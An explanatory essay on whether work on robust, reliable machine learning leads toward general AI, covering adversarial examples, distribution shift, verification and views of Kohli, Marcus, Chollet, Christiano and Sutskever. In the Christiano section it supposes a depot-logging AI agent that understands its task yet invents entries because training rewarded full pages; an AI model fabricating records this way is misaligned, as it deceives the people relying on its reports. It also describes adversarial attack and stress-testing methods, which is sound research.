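# Does work on robust, reliable AI lead toward general AI and general concepts?

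## What robustness, concepts and general intelligence mean in this dispute

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers fit a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. These programs often do well in the laboratory but badly outside it. A large body of research tries to keep them accurate when conditions change and consistent when they repeat the same task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more ambitious goal, a system that could do more or less any intellectual task a person can, including tasks nobody prepared it for.

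Researchers disagree about whether work on robust AI leads toward general AI. Some think the two are one problem, while others think a system can become reliable at one task without learning anything useful for another. Part of the disagreement is about what "robustness" means. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) summarised 380 papers in *A.I. Robustness* and concluded that the term is ill-defined because each subfield approaches it differently.

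### Learning from examples

Engineers can train a neural network to name the object in a photograph. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and it turns the photograph's pixels into a score for every possible label. The engineers collect many photographs and attach the right label to each. Training then adjusts the values until the network's labels mostly match theirs.

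D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the procedure down as follows. The training pairs of picture $X$ and label $Y$ come from some distribution $P$, roughly "the kind of photographs we collected". Training picks a function $f$ that approximately minimises the expected penalty for wrong answers,

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

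where $\ell$ is the penalty on a single picture. The engineers then check $f$ on photographs which they held back from the same collection. A good score there supports a claim about average performance on further pictures from $P$. It supports no claim about any other kind of picture.

Examples are also only ever a partial specification of what people want. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's team on secure and robust AI in 2019, made this point in the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). He said that people use examples to show a machine what to do and leave it to find out how.

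In *The Next Decade in AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2020) describes a simple neural network trained on pairs of binary numbers in which the output always equals the input (0010 goes to 0010, 1000 to 1000). Every number in the training set is even, so every one ends in 0. People see at once that the rule is "copy the input". The network copies even numbers that were not in its training set, such as 1110, but when given 1111 it typically returns 1110. The rule "the last digit is always 0" fits the training pairs exactly as well as "copy everything" does.

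D'Amour and colleagues call this condition underspecification, and compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. Many different functions get the same score on held-out data, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. They trained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times, changing only details such as the random starting values. The copies scored similarly on ordinary tests but differently when tested under new conditions.

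Some of the functions that fit the data rely on a shortcut, a feature that gives right answers in training but isn't what the task is about. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. Such a shortcut does no harm until the model is used on images without the ink. That change would be a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. Shifts can be as mild as grain in a photograph taken in poor light, or as large as a move to a hospital with different machines and patients.

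### Two school buses

Kohli and Marcus both reached for a school bus to explain what goes wrong, and their buses illustrate different problems.

Kohli's bus is an ordinary photograph with a slight alteration, after which a highly accurate network labels it an ostrich. The ostrich comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. They set a computer to search for the smallest alteration $r$ that would turn a picture $x$ into any wrong label $l$ they chose:

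$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m,$$

where $m$ is the number of pixel values and the last condition merely keeps the result a valid picture. Using AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, they turned assorted photographs into "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where the full range of a pixel is 1. The alteration is invisible to a person.

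Random noise does far less harm than deliberate changes. Szegedy and colleagues added enough random noise to handwritten digits to make them hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero. Adversarial robustness is therefore a worst-case property, which depends on whether any misclassified picture lies close to a correctly classified one. Ordinary testing will almost never find such a picture. The weakness has also persisted through a decade of attacks and defences. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still concludes that most networks of a standard design for image recognition have it.

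Robustness to natural shifts is the ability to keep performing when conditions change naturally. Marcus gives the example of a bus lying on its side on a snowy road, which the system fails to recognise. The shift is natural because buses do tip over, and nobody has tampered with the pixels. His picture comes from *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018), which used detailed three-dimensional computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, rendered in many positions. Google's Inception-v3 network correctly labelled 83% of the renders in common upright views. In random positions, its median accuracy per object was 3%, and a tilt of about eight degrees could be enough to make a correct answer wrong.

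The 3% figure overstates how often a driver would meet these failures, since the random positions include buses that are upside down or far from the camera, and these positions are not all equally common on roads. However, Alcorn and colleagues reproduced some of the failures with real photographs they found on the internet. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) puts the experiment on the boundary between adversarial and natural robustness, because someone may search for the bad poses on purpose, but objects can really take those poses.

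### Reliability, and having the concept

Reliability over repeated runs is a separate property. It is rarely an issue for an image network of this kind, which normally gives the same photograph the same label every time. It matters more for agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in several steps and whose behaviour involves chance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes running each task several times, recording the success rate $\hat p_t$ for task $t$, and averaging $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$ over all tasks. If the task is to log a bus arriving at a depot, an agent that is right nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that is right half the time scores 0. An agent that logs the bus as an ostrich every time scores 1, because the score measures how consistent the agent is, not how often it is correct.

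A system can be consistent and still completely incompetent, so "reliability" is best kept for consistent and predictable *success* at tasks the system can do. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover robustness, consistency, predictability and safety. Keeping robustness and reliability separate makes the dispute easier to follow.

None of this amounts to having the concept of a bus. A concept is a representation that lets a system recognise and reason about a kind of thing in cases unlike those it learned from. In the interview, Kohli imagined someone who has just heard that a car has four wheels and moves, and who points at a child's four-wheeled scooter. The teacher can correct them by saying that a car is bigger and people sit inside it, because both already share the ideas in that sentence. Kohli considered it an open problem whether a machine shares them. He agreed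 with his interviewer that one way to find out is to change the situation and ask again, which he called testing "generalization under interventions".

For the bus, that suggests a harder test than the ostrich or the snow. A tester could show the system a kind of vehicle absent from its training data, such as a driverless pod with benches along the walls and a folding ramp. The tester would ask what a bus is for and whether the pod could serve that purpose, then ask again with the doors welded shut or the benches replaced by freezers.

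### What a pass would show

Passing the ostrich test shows that the label stays the same when the pixels change slightly. Some methods can prove this for every change up to a set size, which is called certified robustness. But an image of a bus on its side differs greatly, pixel by pixel, from an image of an upright one, so even such a proof doesn't cover Marcus's example of an overturned bus on a road.

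The significance of a pass on the snow test depends heavily on how the system achieved it. Alcorn and colleagues retrained a network on its ordinary photographs plus the poses of their 30 objects that it had misread. Its median error on new random poses of those same objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error on different objects from the same classes was still 89.2%. The network had mostly learned to recognize particular fire engines, though anyone who tested it only on the familiar objects would have concluded that it could recognize fire engines in general from any side.

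Some newer systems do better. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed rotated objects to people and to a dozen AI systems. With unlimited time, people picked the right one of two labels in 98.9% of cases. The best network trained purely for vision scored 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%, and the accuracy of the GPT-4 and Claude models of the day also dropped sharply. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%. Choosing between two labels for an object on an empty background is much easier than naming a bus in a snowdrift, and all these models are several generations old. Still, the result refutes the claim that neural networks as such cannot recognise tipped-over objects, though it does not show whether Gemini's training data contained many of them.

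Recognising an overturned bus is also different from noticing that it is overturned, which is what an approaching driver most needs to know. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) tests whether models that handle both pictures and text can tell if an object is in its normal orientation and which rotation or flip would restore it. It reports systematic failures.

The pod test comes closest to testing for the concept, but a single right answer is weak evidence because a system could be repeating online text about what buses are for. Each further change to the vehicle makes repetition less likely to work, so continued right answers are stronger evidence, though never proof.

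### Chollet's levels of generalisation

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet informally defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations that differ from those met before. He grades this ability on the most widely used scale from narrow competence to general intelligence.

- **None.** A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position faces no uncertainty, so it has nothing to generalise to.
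- **Local generalisation.** The system handles new cases of a known task, given plenty of examples of the same sort. Chollet's instance is a network that sorts unseen photographs of cats and dogs after training on many labelled ones. He equates this level with "robustness".
- **Broad generalisation.** The system copes with a whole category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not have foreseen. A robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee would qualify. Chollet calls this "flexibility".
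- **Extreme generalisation.** The system handles wholly new kinds of task that share only abstract features with anything before. In 2019 Chollet counted only humans, and possibly some other species, at this level.

Chollet uses "general intelligence" to mean extreme generalisation, and he calls its human-centred form "generality". He adds in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that extreme generalisation must work from little or no new data.

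He also separates what is new to the system from what is new to its developers. If engineers read Marcus and add ten thousand overturned buses to the training set, a later pass on the snow test is local generalisation, because the developers anticipated the case. The same pass would point towards broad generalisation if the developers had never thought about overturned vehicles.

The ostrich example doesn't fit neatly on the ladder. Its pixels are extremely close to those of a training picture, but it isn't an ordinary sample from the known distribution, because a computer searched for it. The pod test is difficult, but it only involves vehicles. A system could pass it and still be a transport specialist, so having a concept is well short of general intelligence.

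Chollet uses "robustness" more narrowly than most people do. The word usually means how well a system's performance holds up when inputs or surroundings differ from those in training, whether or not the differences were foreseen. Robustness in Chollet's sense falls short of generality by definition. If the word covered every possible change of circumstances, it would mean almost the same thing as generality. Marcus goes partway toward that broader meaning by requiring "robust artificial intelligence" to transfer what it learns from one context to another as an ordinary adult would. We can't tell from either definition what a given piece of research will lead to.

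### Necessary, sufficient or useful

"Robustness work leads toward general AI" could mean any of three things.

It could mean that the work is *necessary*, so that nobody will build a general system without it. One general system built without such work would refute this claim. Even if any general system must be robust, researchers might not have to work on robustness directly, because it might arise as a by-product of something else.

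On the boldest reading, work on robustness is sufficient for general intelligence, which will eventually result if systems keep becoming more robust. This is plainly false if robustness means dependability in the everyday sense, since a correct sorting program never fails and has no concepts. A defender has to mean robustness to an ever wider range of unforeseen changes.

Or it could mean only that the work helps, making general AI arrive sooner or become more likely than if the same effort had been spent elsewhere. This is the most modest claim and the hardest to test, because it requires a comparison with research that nobody did.

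Three positions recur in the argument. Kohli holds that machine learning in general and the robustness problem "are not different from each other", so progress on one is progress on the other. Sceptics, who draw on Marcus and on Chollet's levels, answer that engineers can make a system dependable within a narrow task without it acquiring concepts that carry over to new situations. Those who follow the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods backed by more computation win in the long run, expect general progress to produce robustness rather than the reverse.

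## The case that robustness work leads toward general AI

Kohli made the case in pieces over the course of his interview with Wiblin and Harris. The argument starts from what machine learning does and ends with the question of whether people and machines can share concepts. His remark that machine learning and the robustness problem are not different came when he was asked what someone should do if they want a safety job but can only find an ordinary one in machine learning. He answered that every practitioner, whatever their job is called, should be asking whether their system generalises and whether it is robust.

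### Learning as translation

Kohli described machine learning as a "translation service". A customer brings a specification, a statement of what the system should do, and gets back a system that supposedly does it. The specification might be labelled photographs or experience of acting in some environment. It is always incomplete, so the translation has to fill gaps. The network's design and training make some ways of filling them more likely than others, and researchers call these tendencies inductive biases.

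A network generalises if it does what the customer intended in cases its training examples didn't cover. Kohli sees robustness the same way. A network that has memorised its photographs of buses fails to generalise to new ones, and a network that has come to rely on dry roads isn't robust to snow.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a formula that makes the connection more exact. Ordinary training tries to keep down the expected penalty $R_P(f)$ on pictures like the ones the engineers collected. Robust training tries to keep down

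$$R_{\text{robust}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much two pictures differ and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. The penalty now falls on the network's worst answer to any picture within $\epsilon$ of the photograph $x$, not on its answer to $x$ itself. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the only such picture is the photograph, and the formula turns back into the ordinary one.

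So ordinary learning is a special case of robust learning in which the only requirement is to fit the examples. Kohli made much the same point when he said that agreement with labelled examples is a very simple specification. His team used the same tools to make networks satisfy richer specifications. When his interviewer asked which research without a safety label would most help reliability, he named optimisation, the general mathematics of finding the best value of a function.

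Researchers usually keep $\epsilon$ small because a small change shouldn't alter the right answer. In principle, the set of permitted pictures could be much larger. It could include the same bus in snow or on its side, and eventually every picture of any bus. A network that made no mistakes on that set would recognise buses in general. Probably the most appealing version of the thesis is that as researchers widen the set of changes a system must withstand, withstanding them eventually becomes general competence.

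### Searching for failures

Kohli's team had three methods for making systems match their specifications, and all of them can be written in terms of one quantity. Suppose the specification is that a picture $x$ of a bus must keep its label under every change in some set $S(x)$. The network gives each possible label $j$ a score $z_j$. The specification holds if the score for "bus" stays ahead even in the worst case:

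$$m(x)=\min_{x'\in S(x)}\Big[z_{\text{bus}}(x')-\max_{j\ne\text{bus}}z_j(x')\Big]>0.$$

Adversarial testing searches the set for a picture where the lead is negative. One such picture disproves the specification. If the search finds none, the specification may still be false, because a better search might have found one. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) reports that many networks looked robust against weak attacks but got almost nothing right against stronger ones.

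Kohli explained the need for such searches by comparing them with a job interview. An interviewer can learn a lot about a candidate from a few answers because the interviewer is also human and has some idea how people think. A tester can't assume that a neural network that classifies a bus as an ostrich thinks like a person. The tester should therefore choose each question based on the previous answers, as some computerised school exams do. Even if a self-driving car completes a journey without trouble, the way it drove can suggest which journey to test next.

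Random questions are a poor substitute. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

Kohli and colleagues applied the idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In one version, the search repeatedly changed the agent's surroundings to lower its expected reward. In another, a second program learned from the agent's past failures to predict which situations would cause more. The researchers found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find. Agents matched people on average at navigating three-dimensional mazes but failed completely on some very simple ones, and still failed after the researchers removed many of the walls.

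The mazes are better evidence for the thesis than the ostrich, because nothing about them is invisible or unnatural. An agent that can solve complicated mazes but can't cross a nearly empty one has probably not learned what a maze is. The search for robustness failures revealed a gap in what the agent had learned that a good average score had hidden.

### Asking infinitely many questions at once

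Formal verification instead calculates a lower bound on the worst-case lead, $m(x)$. If that bound is positive, the specification holds for every picture in the set, including those nobody tested.

Kohli called this asking the network an infinite number of questions at once. Checking them one by one would exhaust all the computing power in the universe, even for a small network. But six equations, one for each wall, the floor and the ceiling, are enough to enclose the infinitely many points in a room. His team enclosed the set of altered pictures in a similar way and worked out what each layer of the network did to the whole enclosure.

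The simplest version, interval bound propagation, needs only arithmetic. Suppose one pixel can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and another anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2, and a unit in the network computes $2p_1-3p_2+1$. Its output can't be lower than $2(0.4)-3(0.2)+1=1.2$ or higher than $2(0.6)-3(0.1)+1=1.9$. The same kind of calculation then uses each layer's ranges to find the next layer's, up to the scores.

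The ranges tend to be too wide. If two units both copy the first pixel, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and allows any difference from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this slack can build up until the calculation fails to prove a true property. Kohli and colleagues reduced the slack by treating verification as a search for the largest possible violation and using duality, a mathematical technique, to add constraints that shrink the enclosure. Their method never proves a false property, though it can still fail to prove a true one.

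The remaining method is to train networks to satisfy the specification. Interval bounds are quick to compute and change smoothly as training adjusts the network's weights, so training can increase the guaranteed lead along with ordinary accuracy. On two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes), the team guaranteed a lower error rate against any attacker than the best earlier methods had.

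These are real achievements, but they concern small changes to small pictures. To get from here to general AI, the argument needs another step.

### From specifications to concepts

Kohli thought that proving things about networks was hard, but that saying what to prove was harder: "you can only verify what you can specify." Checking a network against its training examples is trivial. Checking that its answer stays the same, or changes in the right way, when the input changes is difficult but possible. It is much less clear how to specify the things people usually care about. If a network is supposed to do arithmetic, researchers can write down the equation and check the network against it, but they have no equation for what counts as a cat.

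People get by without one because they can talk to each other. When the teacher in Kohli's scooter example corrects the learner, the teacher adjusts the learner's existing concept of a car using other concepts they share. By contrast, Kohli called showing a machine inputs and the right outputs "a very poor form of teaching".

This matters more as systems become more general. A narrow product needs only a narrow specification language. For a program that predicts bus arrivals, that language has to cover little more than stops and times. A general system could receive any request, so its users would need a language about as broad as the one they use with each other. Kohli thought researchers could get there either by building a translator between the machine's concepts and ours or by building a machine whose abstractions resemble ours from the start.

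The strongest version of the case assumes only that nobody can make a system dependable on open-ended tasks unless it shares enough of our concepts to identify the task. If so, researchers who keep pursuing dependability will eventually have to work on concepts, whether or not they set out to build a general intelligence. The argument doesn't require robustness techniques such as interval arithmetic to develop into intelligence themselves.

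Some of this has happened since 2019. People now routinely give language models tasks in ordinary English. Kohli and colleagues had also called for systems that take a partial specification and learn the rest from human judgements of the systems' behaviour. Developers now train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. People still dispute whether the models have the concepts behind the words. Kohli expected that dispute, since he said better language processing would be useful but would leave open whether the machine really understood.

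### Robustness as a measure of progress

Carlini and colleagues offer a more modest reason to connect the two kinds of research. They see work on defences against adversarial examples as a way to measure progress toward human-level abilities. They also want such defences for practical reasons, because real attackers exist and because an attacker is a good way to find out how badly a system can fail. Most of their paper is practical advice on testing these defences.

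By 2019 machines had come close to people, or passed them, on many standard tests, including Go and naming the objects in photographs. Adversarial attacks exposed a remaining difference that accuracy on those tests could no longer show much about. An altered input could reduce a network with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, far below what the least informed person would manage. Carlini and colleagues took this as a sign that people and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways. They called adversarial robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", meaning that it captures something ordinary accuracy does not.

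The gap was still there five years later. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that its best network correctly named 7,371 of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Three people and GPT-4 then tried the 2,629 it got wrong. The study assumed that they would have named all the others correctly, which makes their overall accuracy about 90% for the people and about 85% for GPT-4, compared with 74% for the network.

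The comparison is rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and the study classed 727 of the failures as invalid pictures, so part of the gap comes from the attack spoiling the image rather than the network misreading it. Using people as the standard is a deeper problem, because a computer can search for the alteration that fools a particular network, but nobody can run the same search on a particular brain. Carlini and colleagues mention evidence that some adversarial examples also fool people who have very little time to look.

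Even if the small-change test is a good measure of progress, training systems to pass it may not be a good way to make progress. Carlini and colleagues also caution that a system that fails the test will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks, but a system that passes may fail under them too. A network that still confuses buses with ostriches is therefore some way from human-level vision, but one that has stopped doing so could be almost as far away.

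### Consistency as a missing part of general AI

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has repeatedly said that today's AI systems lack consistency. In January 2025 he told the newsletter Big Technology that one would want an AGI to show "consistent, robust behavior across the board". On the 20VC podcast in 2026 he listed greater consistency, continual learning, long-term planning and better memory among the major advances still needed. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him describing current systems as "jagged intelligences", which do amazing things when someone asks a question one way but fail at quite elementary things when the wording changes slightly.

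Hassabis seems to mean two things by consistency. The first is robustness in the usual sense, which a system lacks if it fails when a question is reworded, because rewording is a small change of input. The second is generality. In New Delhi in February 2026, he also complained of "inconsistency across tasks", and Das reports in *Modern systems good but inconsistent* that he gave the example of general models playing chess at almost amateur level. A system that wins medals in mathematics but plays chess poorly lacks generality. Developers could improve its chess by training it on a great many games, and it might still be just as sensitive to wording.

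Rewording fits Kohli's argument better. If a system solves a problem in one wording but fails in another that means the same, it was relying partly on the wording instead of the concept. Human experts do sometimes make mistakes on trivial problems in their own field, although Hassabis told the same audience that they don't. But an expert rarely fails at elementary mathematics because somebody has rephrased the question.

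Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that by October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year. He defines AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. That definition comes close to requiring consistency, since a system that loses its abilities when a question changes doesn't fully have them. This doesn't show that research aimed at consistency is the way to reach AGI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with autonomous agents, and consistency could be a by-product of that progress.

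Kohli pursued robustness directly because he thought it enables progress, whereas many people in the field see safety work as taking effort away from the real work. He asked his interviewer to imagine driving a car around the world. A seatbelt hardly affects the chance of completing a one-kilometre trip, but it matters a great deal over the whole journey. Small chances of error accumulate in a similar way when agents work through long tasks. The analogy makes a good case that robustness work is useful, and perhaps indispensable in practice, but it doesn't show that the work is sufficient, since a seatbelt doesn't move the car.

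### Whether the thesis is true by definition

If the set of changes a system must handle keeps widening until it covers every change and every task, robustness becomes the same thing as generality by definition. But this doesn't show whether existing robustness research is getting any closer to such a system. In one example from Kohli and colleagues, a network mistakes a sloth for a race car after no pixel has changed by more than 0.0078. Someone who defends research on changes of that size by saying that complete robustness would be general intelligence is using "robustness" in two different senses.

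A related difficulty is that someone has to define the set. A formula can define small pixel changes, but only someone who already has the concept of a bus can define "every picture of a bus". Training on such a set would convey that person's concept to the machine as more examples, which Kohli thought a poor way to teach. When his interviewer asked how anyone could check whether a machine has the concepts or is merely imitating them, he replied, "that's why we're all here". Robustness research and general AI both need concepts, but Kohli didn't claim that his methods would supply them.

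Kohli's own comparison with ordinary software also raises a doubt. He recalled how often Windows used to crash, and credited decades of work on testing and verification with making crashes rare. This is grounds for optimism, as he took it to be, if the goal is dependable products, but Windows became more dependable without gaining any concepts. A defender can answer that programmers wrote out what Windows should do line by line, while a learning system has to work out most of its task from examples, so making it dependable involves generalisation in a way that fixing Windows didn't. That seems right, but it shows only that dependable learning requires generalisation. The thesis also requires that work on dependability improve generalisation beyond the cases the engineers had in mind.

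Stated this way, the thesis is no longer circular, because it could turn out to be false. If it is true, making a system robust to a specified set of changes will also improve its performance on changes outside that set. Experiments on adversarial training can test this directly. A theorem about causal models provides another way to avoid the circularity. It is meant to prove that an agent that copes with enough different shifts must have learned how its world works.

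### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, responded to Kohli's views on the same podcast a few weeks later, though he had only skimmed the transcript. *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) reproduces the exchange. Christiano agreed that there is a "tight linkage" between getting AI systems to do what people want and making them more capable. He also accepted that communicating goals to a machine is much like communicating them to a person, and regarded doing so as a capability problem. He said that giving a listener a perfect model of himself would solve the communication problem.

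But he didn't think this problem mattered most in the long run. He was more worried about systems that understand quite well what people want but aren't trying to help them get it.

Suppose a bus depot uses an AI agent to log arrivals. If the agent logs a delivery van as a bus, it may lack the concept of a bus, and Kohli's programme is aimed at failures of that kind. But suppose the agent knows what a bus is and what the manager wants the log for, and invents entries because its training rewarded full pages. Teaching it more about buses won't help, because it already understands the specification. A better grasp of what the manager wants might even help it invent entries that she won't recognise as false.

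Christiano's distinction is compatible with a link between robustness and capability, but it limits which failures the link can explain. When a system fails because it doesn't understand the task, it plausibly becomes more robust as it acquires better concepts. But a system can have every concept it needs and still fail for other reasons. Kohli's claim that robustness and generalisation are one problem fits failures of understanding, but it doesn't obviously fit the others unless "generalisation" includes a system's aims as well as its knowledge.

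Wiblin and Harris present the thesis as good news for safety, since ordinary research would then automatically make AI safer. Christiano pointed out that if all AI work increases in proportion, everything happens sooner, including the dangerous parts. On his account, the average piece of AI research contributes nothing, "almost by definition", to whether things go well in the long term. If robustness research is just capability research, there is much less reason to single it out as safety research.

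He still liked most of what Kohli's team was doing. Ordinary training doesn't constrain what a system does in new situations where a failure could be catastrophic, while adversarial testing and verification at least try to. He said the basic weakness of the testing is that the adversary "isn't going to think of everything". He expected commercial pressure to solve many of the remaining problems, because a product that misunderstands its users doesn't sell. But a system that understands its users and isn't trying to help them could sell very well for a while, so he thought people who care about the long term should be more selective about which problems they work on than Kohli's advice suggests.

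## The case that robustness work leaves concept learning untouched

Kohli's argument holds only if work on dependability improves a system in cases its engineers hadn't thought of, and sceptics doubt that it usually does. Most of these sceptics were attacking the broader idea that success at particular tasks adds up to general intelligence, rather than writing about robustness research in particular. Some of their arguments apply to robustness better than others.

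### The first-step fallacy

Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists four assumptions that she thinks make AI researchers overconfident. One is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People hailed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM described its question-answering system Watson as a first step too, and people called OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 a "step toward general intelligence". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this way of thinking the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

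Mitchell credits the phrase to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation in 1952. By the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers, and many of them thought a working system was close. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that early progress had misled them, because the many problems they had solved quickly were the simplest ones.

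Bar-Hillel's example, in an appendix called *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, is the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy who finds his lost toy box. A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could work this out. A programmer could add a special rule for the sentence, but the rule would fail on the next example. A program that goes by neighbouring words might use "inkstand" to choose the writing pen correctly in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it would then wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen".

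Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success looks so impressive. By his estimate, a twenty-word Russian sentence has a few tens of thousands of possible English renderings if about twelve of its words are ambiguous. A program that resolves all but four of those words, with three possible translations each, leaves only $3^4=81$ renderings of the sentence. The program has eliminated almost all the possibilities, but the four remaining words may be the ones that require knowledge of the world. He borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for the belief that the last fifth of a problem will take a fifth of the effort.

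Bar-Hillel was wrong about what machines could ever do, since current language models routinely settle ambiguities like the one about the pen. When colleagues suggested giving the machine the relevant knowledge, he dismissed a universal encyclopedia as "utterly chimerical", yet training on enormous amounts of text has supplied something fairly close to one. His view of how to improve translation has held up better, because nobody built today's systems by adding more special rules to the programs of the 1950s.

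The fallacy is a mistake in reasoning, so pointing it out doesn't show that any particular piece of narrow work won't lead toward general AI. People greeted Deep Blue and GPT-3 in much the same terms, but Deep Blue could only play chess, while GPT-3's successors are the general-purpose systems people use now. Someone trying to tell the two apart in advance would have had to ask whether each system's method could do anything else.

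Kohli expects a connection because ordinary and robust learning are versions of the same mathematical problem, so he doesn't simply commit the fallacy. But the idea of gradually widening the set of permitted changes, from invisible alterations to every possible picture of a bus, assumes a continuum. The same formula describes both ends, but that doesn't mean the same methods work at both. Interval arithmetic can enclose all the pictures within a tiny distance of a photograph, and nobody knows how to draw a similar enclosure around all the pictures of buses.

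### Skill that engineers can buy

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a known task without making it any better at generalising, either by building in their own knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data.

Engineers building a camera to recognise buses entering a depot could program it to treat any large moving object in the entrance lane as a bus, or train it on a million photographs of that entrance. Either method might make the camera extremely dependable without making it any quicker at learning to recognise trams. According to Chollet, a system with only "trace amounts" of generalisation can master any task for which its developers can generate unlimited training data, including any video game.

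He thinks something like this has happened with chatbots. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would say that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. A trick question about one kilo of each is common online, and the model repeated the familiar answer. Developers later fixed that prompt. *Deep Learning with Python* says more than 25,000 people are employed full-time to review failures and write better answers, and compares the work to whack-a-mole, because fixing one prompt leaves the underlying weakness in place. The feathers example is several generations out of date, and the book's claim that scaling has brought no progress on such weaknesses needs checking against newer systems. Still, the example shows how developers can make a product more dependable by fixing one failure at a time.

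Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped name adversarial examples, made a similar complaint in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025. He said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that he found it hard to reconcile their excellent test scores with their behaviour in use. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, and when told about the second it may bring back the first.

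One explanation Sutskever offered was that developers want good scores when they release a model, so they build training environments that resemble the tests. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said the models are like the first student, only more so.

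Sutskever made these remarks in a conversation, without measurements to support them, and presented the explanation about tests as a possibility. He also runs a company, Safe Superintelligence, that is betting on a different approach. Some of what he said counts against the sceptics. He called human robustness "staggering" and thought it might come from the same source as people's ability to learn quickly. People are reliable even at mathematics and programming, which evolution can't have prepared them for, so he suspected that they have a better way of learning. If he is right, robustness and generalisation have a common cause, but getting both would mean finding that better way of learning, and fixing individual failures might never reveal it.

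*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills covers everything we mean by the word, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The argument about bought skill depends on the observation that two systems with the same score can differ in how well they would cope with something new, so it doesn't require Chollet's definition.

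Chollet claims that more data can improve performance without improving generalisation. If so, a dependable product doesn't by itself prove progress towards general AI. But the work behind the product may still have contributed to that progress, because Chollet's claim doesn't establish how often skill gained from more data stays narrow.

### Why a network copies only even numbers

The network that turns 1111 into 1110 after training on even numbers is small enough to work through by hand. In the simplest version, each output digit is a weighted sum of the four input digits,

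$$y_i = w_{i1}x_1+w_{i2}x_2+w_{i3}x_3+w_{i4}x_4.$$

The right answer for $y_i$ is just $x_i$, because the task is to copy. After each example, training changes every weight by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\,(y_i-x_i)\,x_j,$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The last factor, $x_j$, is what causes the trouble. In an even number $x_4$ is 0, so $\Delta w_{i4}$ is 0 as well. The weights leading from the last input digit never change, however long training goes on, and they stay near zero if they started there. Training also pushes the other weights into the last output digit towards zero, since the right answer there has always been 0. When 1111 comes along, the first three digits come out correctly and the last comes out as roughly 0.

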